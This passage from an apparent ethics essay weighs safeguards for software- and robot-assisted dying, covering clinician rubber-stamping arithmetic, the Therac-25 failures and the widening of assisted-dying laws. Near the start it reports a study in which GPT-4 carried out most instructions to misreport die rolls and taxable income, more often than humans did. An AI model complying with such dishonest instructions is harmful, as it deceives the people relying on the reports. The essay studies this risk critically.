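Requiring human approval also assumes that the humans will try to get it right. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how honest people are when they delegate a task (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money if they reported a higher number. In some conditions, a machine reported the number for them.

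| How participants reported the die rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get the machine to lie by turning a dial towards profit, without having to say how it should cheat.

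In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for other people or language models to carry out. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that humans obeyed 42% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In a game about declaring income for tax, humans obeyed 26% and the model 61%. The humans often refused even though obeying would have earned them a bonus. An explicit ban on misreporting in that task was the most effective warning the researchers gave the models, and general reminders about honesty were less effective.

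The stakes were tiny, at most six cents a roll, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Few hospital managers would treat a death as lightly as a die roll. In the die-roll task, people who gave written instructions also did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The vagueness of the dial seems to have mattered more than whether the instructions went to a machine or a human.

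That is still a warning for anyone designing case C. A manager who would never write "approve patients who don't qualify" might set a target for shorter waiting lists, and the software might meet it by approving doubtful requests. A nurse who received a similar instruction could object or report it. A hospital should therefore have to give the software exact, published criteria and no targets. This wouldn't stop everyone, since a quarter of participants cheated even when they had to write out the rules.

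### Ten people wrongly passed

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the machine passes 820 people, ten of whom lack decision-making capacity. Suppose a clinician must then approve each request before anyone helps the patient to die. If the clinician assesses every patient independently and catches nine in ten of the machine's mistakes, one person is wrongly authorised.

Now suppose the clinician is busy and accepts 80% of verdicts without checking them. On average, eight of the ten mistakes go through unchecked. The clinician examines the other two and usually catches them, so about eight people are still wrongly authorised. If *a* is the share of verdicts that the clinician accepts without checking, the expected number of people wrongly authorised is 10*a* + (1 − *a*), or 1 + 9*a*.

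| Verdicts accepted without checking | People wrongly authorised, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 80% | 8.2 |
| All | 10 |

To keep the number at two or below, the clinician could accept no more than one verdict in nine unchecked. That limit would be hard to sustain, because 810 of the machine's 820 approvals are right. A clinician who approved two requests a month would see a wrong one about every three and a half years and would probably never learn that it was wrong, so accepting the machine's verdicts unchecked would seem to work very well.

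Coaching would weaken even an independent check. Suppose relatives have coached four of the ten people so well that no assessor would notice. A clinician who checked every case would then miss those four and, on average, 0.6 of the other six.

### Which safeguards would help, and what would they cost?

The calculation supports having the clinician assess the patient and record a conclusion before seeing the software's assessment. If the two disagree, a second clinician should see the patient, since the British GPs sometimes abandoned a right answer after seeing bad advice. The main drawback is that this saves almost no clinical time, which removes much of the reason to buy the software. It would also delay people who qualify. If the clinician wrongly doubted one in ten of the 810 people with capacity, 81 would have to wait for another assessment.

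The patient should also confirm the wish immediately before the life-ending step. An open question such as "What would you like to happen now?" is a better test than "Are you ready?", because a drowsy or compliant person can answer the second with a nod. Asking for confirmation protects people who have changed their minds, but does much less for those under pressure, who may give the same answer again. Requiring it can also harm patients who expect to lose capacity. In 2018 Audrey Parker, a Canadian with terminal cancer, said the rule on final consent was making her die earlier than she wanted, because she feared she might be unable to confirm her request later. Canada's Parliament later created an exception that lets some patients consent in advance.

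The robot also needs a stop control that doesn't depend on its software. Anyone in the room, including the patient, should be able to use it, and a loss of power should also stop the robot. After a stop, the robot shouldn't be able to continue until a clinician has spoken to the patient again. In November 1985 Canadian regulators asked AECL to make the Therac-25 shut down completely after certain faults, so that operators couldn't press a key to proceed. AECL only reduced the number of restarts it allowed from five to three. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of the deaths, lists the machine's failure to shut down permanently among the causes.

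Such a stop would sometimes interrupt a death that the patient still wanted, and a relative who opposed the decision could use it to obstruct the process. If false alarms were common, staff might get used to restarting the robot without checking why it had stopped, as the operators of the Therac-25 did with their machine. Once the drug has begun to take effect, the stop no longer fully protects the patient, who then needs someone who can decide what to do.

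That is one reason for a clinician to stay in the room, where they can notice fear, ask a relative to leave or hear that "hang on" means "stop". But Leveson argues that relying on operators to catch errors is unrealistic, particularly if the machine gives them no way to do so. The clinician would need to see and hear the patient directly, know how the robot tends to fail, and have no other patient to watch. This would take about as much staff time as having the clinician perform the act. It would also take some privacy away from patients who want only their family there.

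Someone independent of the hospital and the manufacturer should review every death and look for patterns across hospitals. When the Therac-25 accidents began, American rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA. A government study from that decade found that the agency knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that occurred in hospitals. Reviewers would need recordings of the assessment and the death. Some patients would not want strangers to watch their last conversation, and a service that respected that wish would have less evidence if something went wrong.

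The reviewers could also check whether clinicians were making their own decisions by measuring how often they disagreed with the machine. In the example, a clinician who examined everyone would disagree about 90 of the 820 people the machine passed (11%), nine of them correctly and 81 wrongly. A clinician who accepted 80% of verdicts unchecked would disagree about only 18 (2%). A low rate of disagreement might also mean that the machine was very good, so reviewers would need to include test cases with actors, where they knew that the right answer was no.

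All of this would do little to stop a hospital from offering assisted dying because care costs more. Even with proper supervision, a competent and sincere patient may ask to die because nobody has offered enough help at home. A service could require that patients first receive a real offer of care with a start date, and could keep budget managers out of the assessment. It could also forbid staff and software to raise assisted dying before the patient does. The Australian state of Victoria put such a ban on health practitioners in its 2017 law, but critics objected that some patients would never learn they had the option.

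### Would case B lead to case C?

Someone could find case B acceptable in itself, where a clinician authorises the death and a supervised robot performs it, and still oppose it for fear of what would follow. The reasons for accepting case B don't logically require accepting case C, because skill at performing a procedure is not evidence of good judgement. The fear must therefore be about what legislators, courts and hospitals would do once the robots were in use.

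Assisted dying laws have widened in several places. Canada began in 2016 with patients whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec court struck down that condition in 2019, which led Canada to extend eligibility in 2021 to people whose death wasn't reasonably foreseeable. This group made up about 4% of Canada's assisted deaths in 2024. Parliament also planned to include people whose only condition was a mental illness, but postponed this in 2023 and again in 2024. Belgium extended its law in 2014 to some terminally ill minors.

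Oregon, by contrast, has kept its limits on prognosis and on who performs the final act since its law took effect in 1997. It has loosened other rules, for example by letting patients who are very close to death skip the waiting period. Widening is therefore common but not inevitable. It also isn't always a mistake, since many supporters of the Canadian change thought the original law unfairly excluded people who were suffering just as much.

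Most of these changes concerned who could receive help. A move from case B to case C would change who decides, and the closest precedents for that are in the United States. In 2023 Washington State and Hawaii let some advanced nurses do assessments that only doctors could do before, and Washington also included physician assistants. Supporters argued that patients couldn't find enough doctors, especially in rural areas. Tonkens gives much the same reason for using robots, and legislators could easily hear it again, but software, unlike a nurse, can't be held responsible for the decision.

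A legislature could make the change harder by requiring by law that a human clinician assess the patient and authorise the death. Opponents would reply that a later legislature could repeal the requirement, but that is true of any safeguard, including a ban on case B.

The more likely route from B to C wouldn't need a new law. A hospital might introduce assessment software to help clinicians, then give each clinician more patients because the software saved time. Clinicians would still sign every authorisation, but many would simply approve the software's result. If their rate of disagreement fell from 11% to 2% while the software did no better on the test cases than before, the hospital would already be close to case C.
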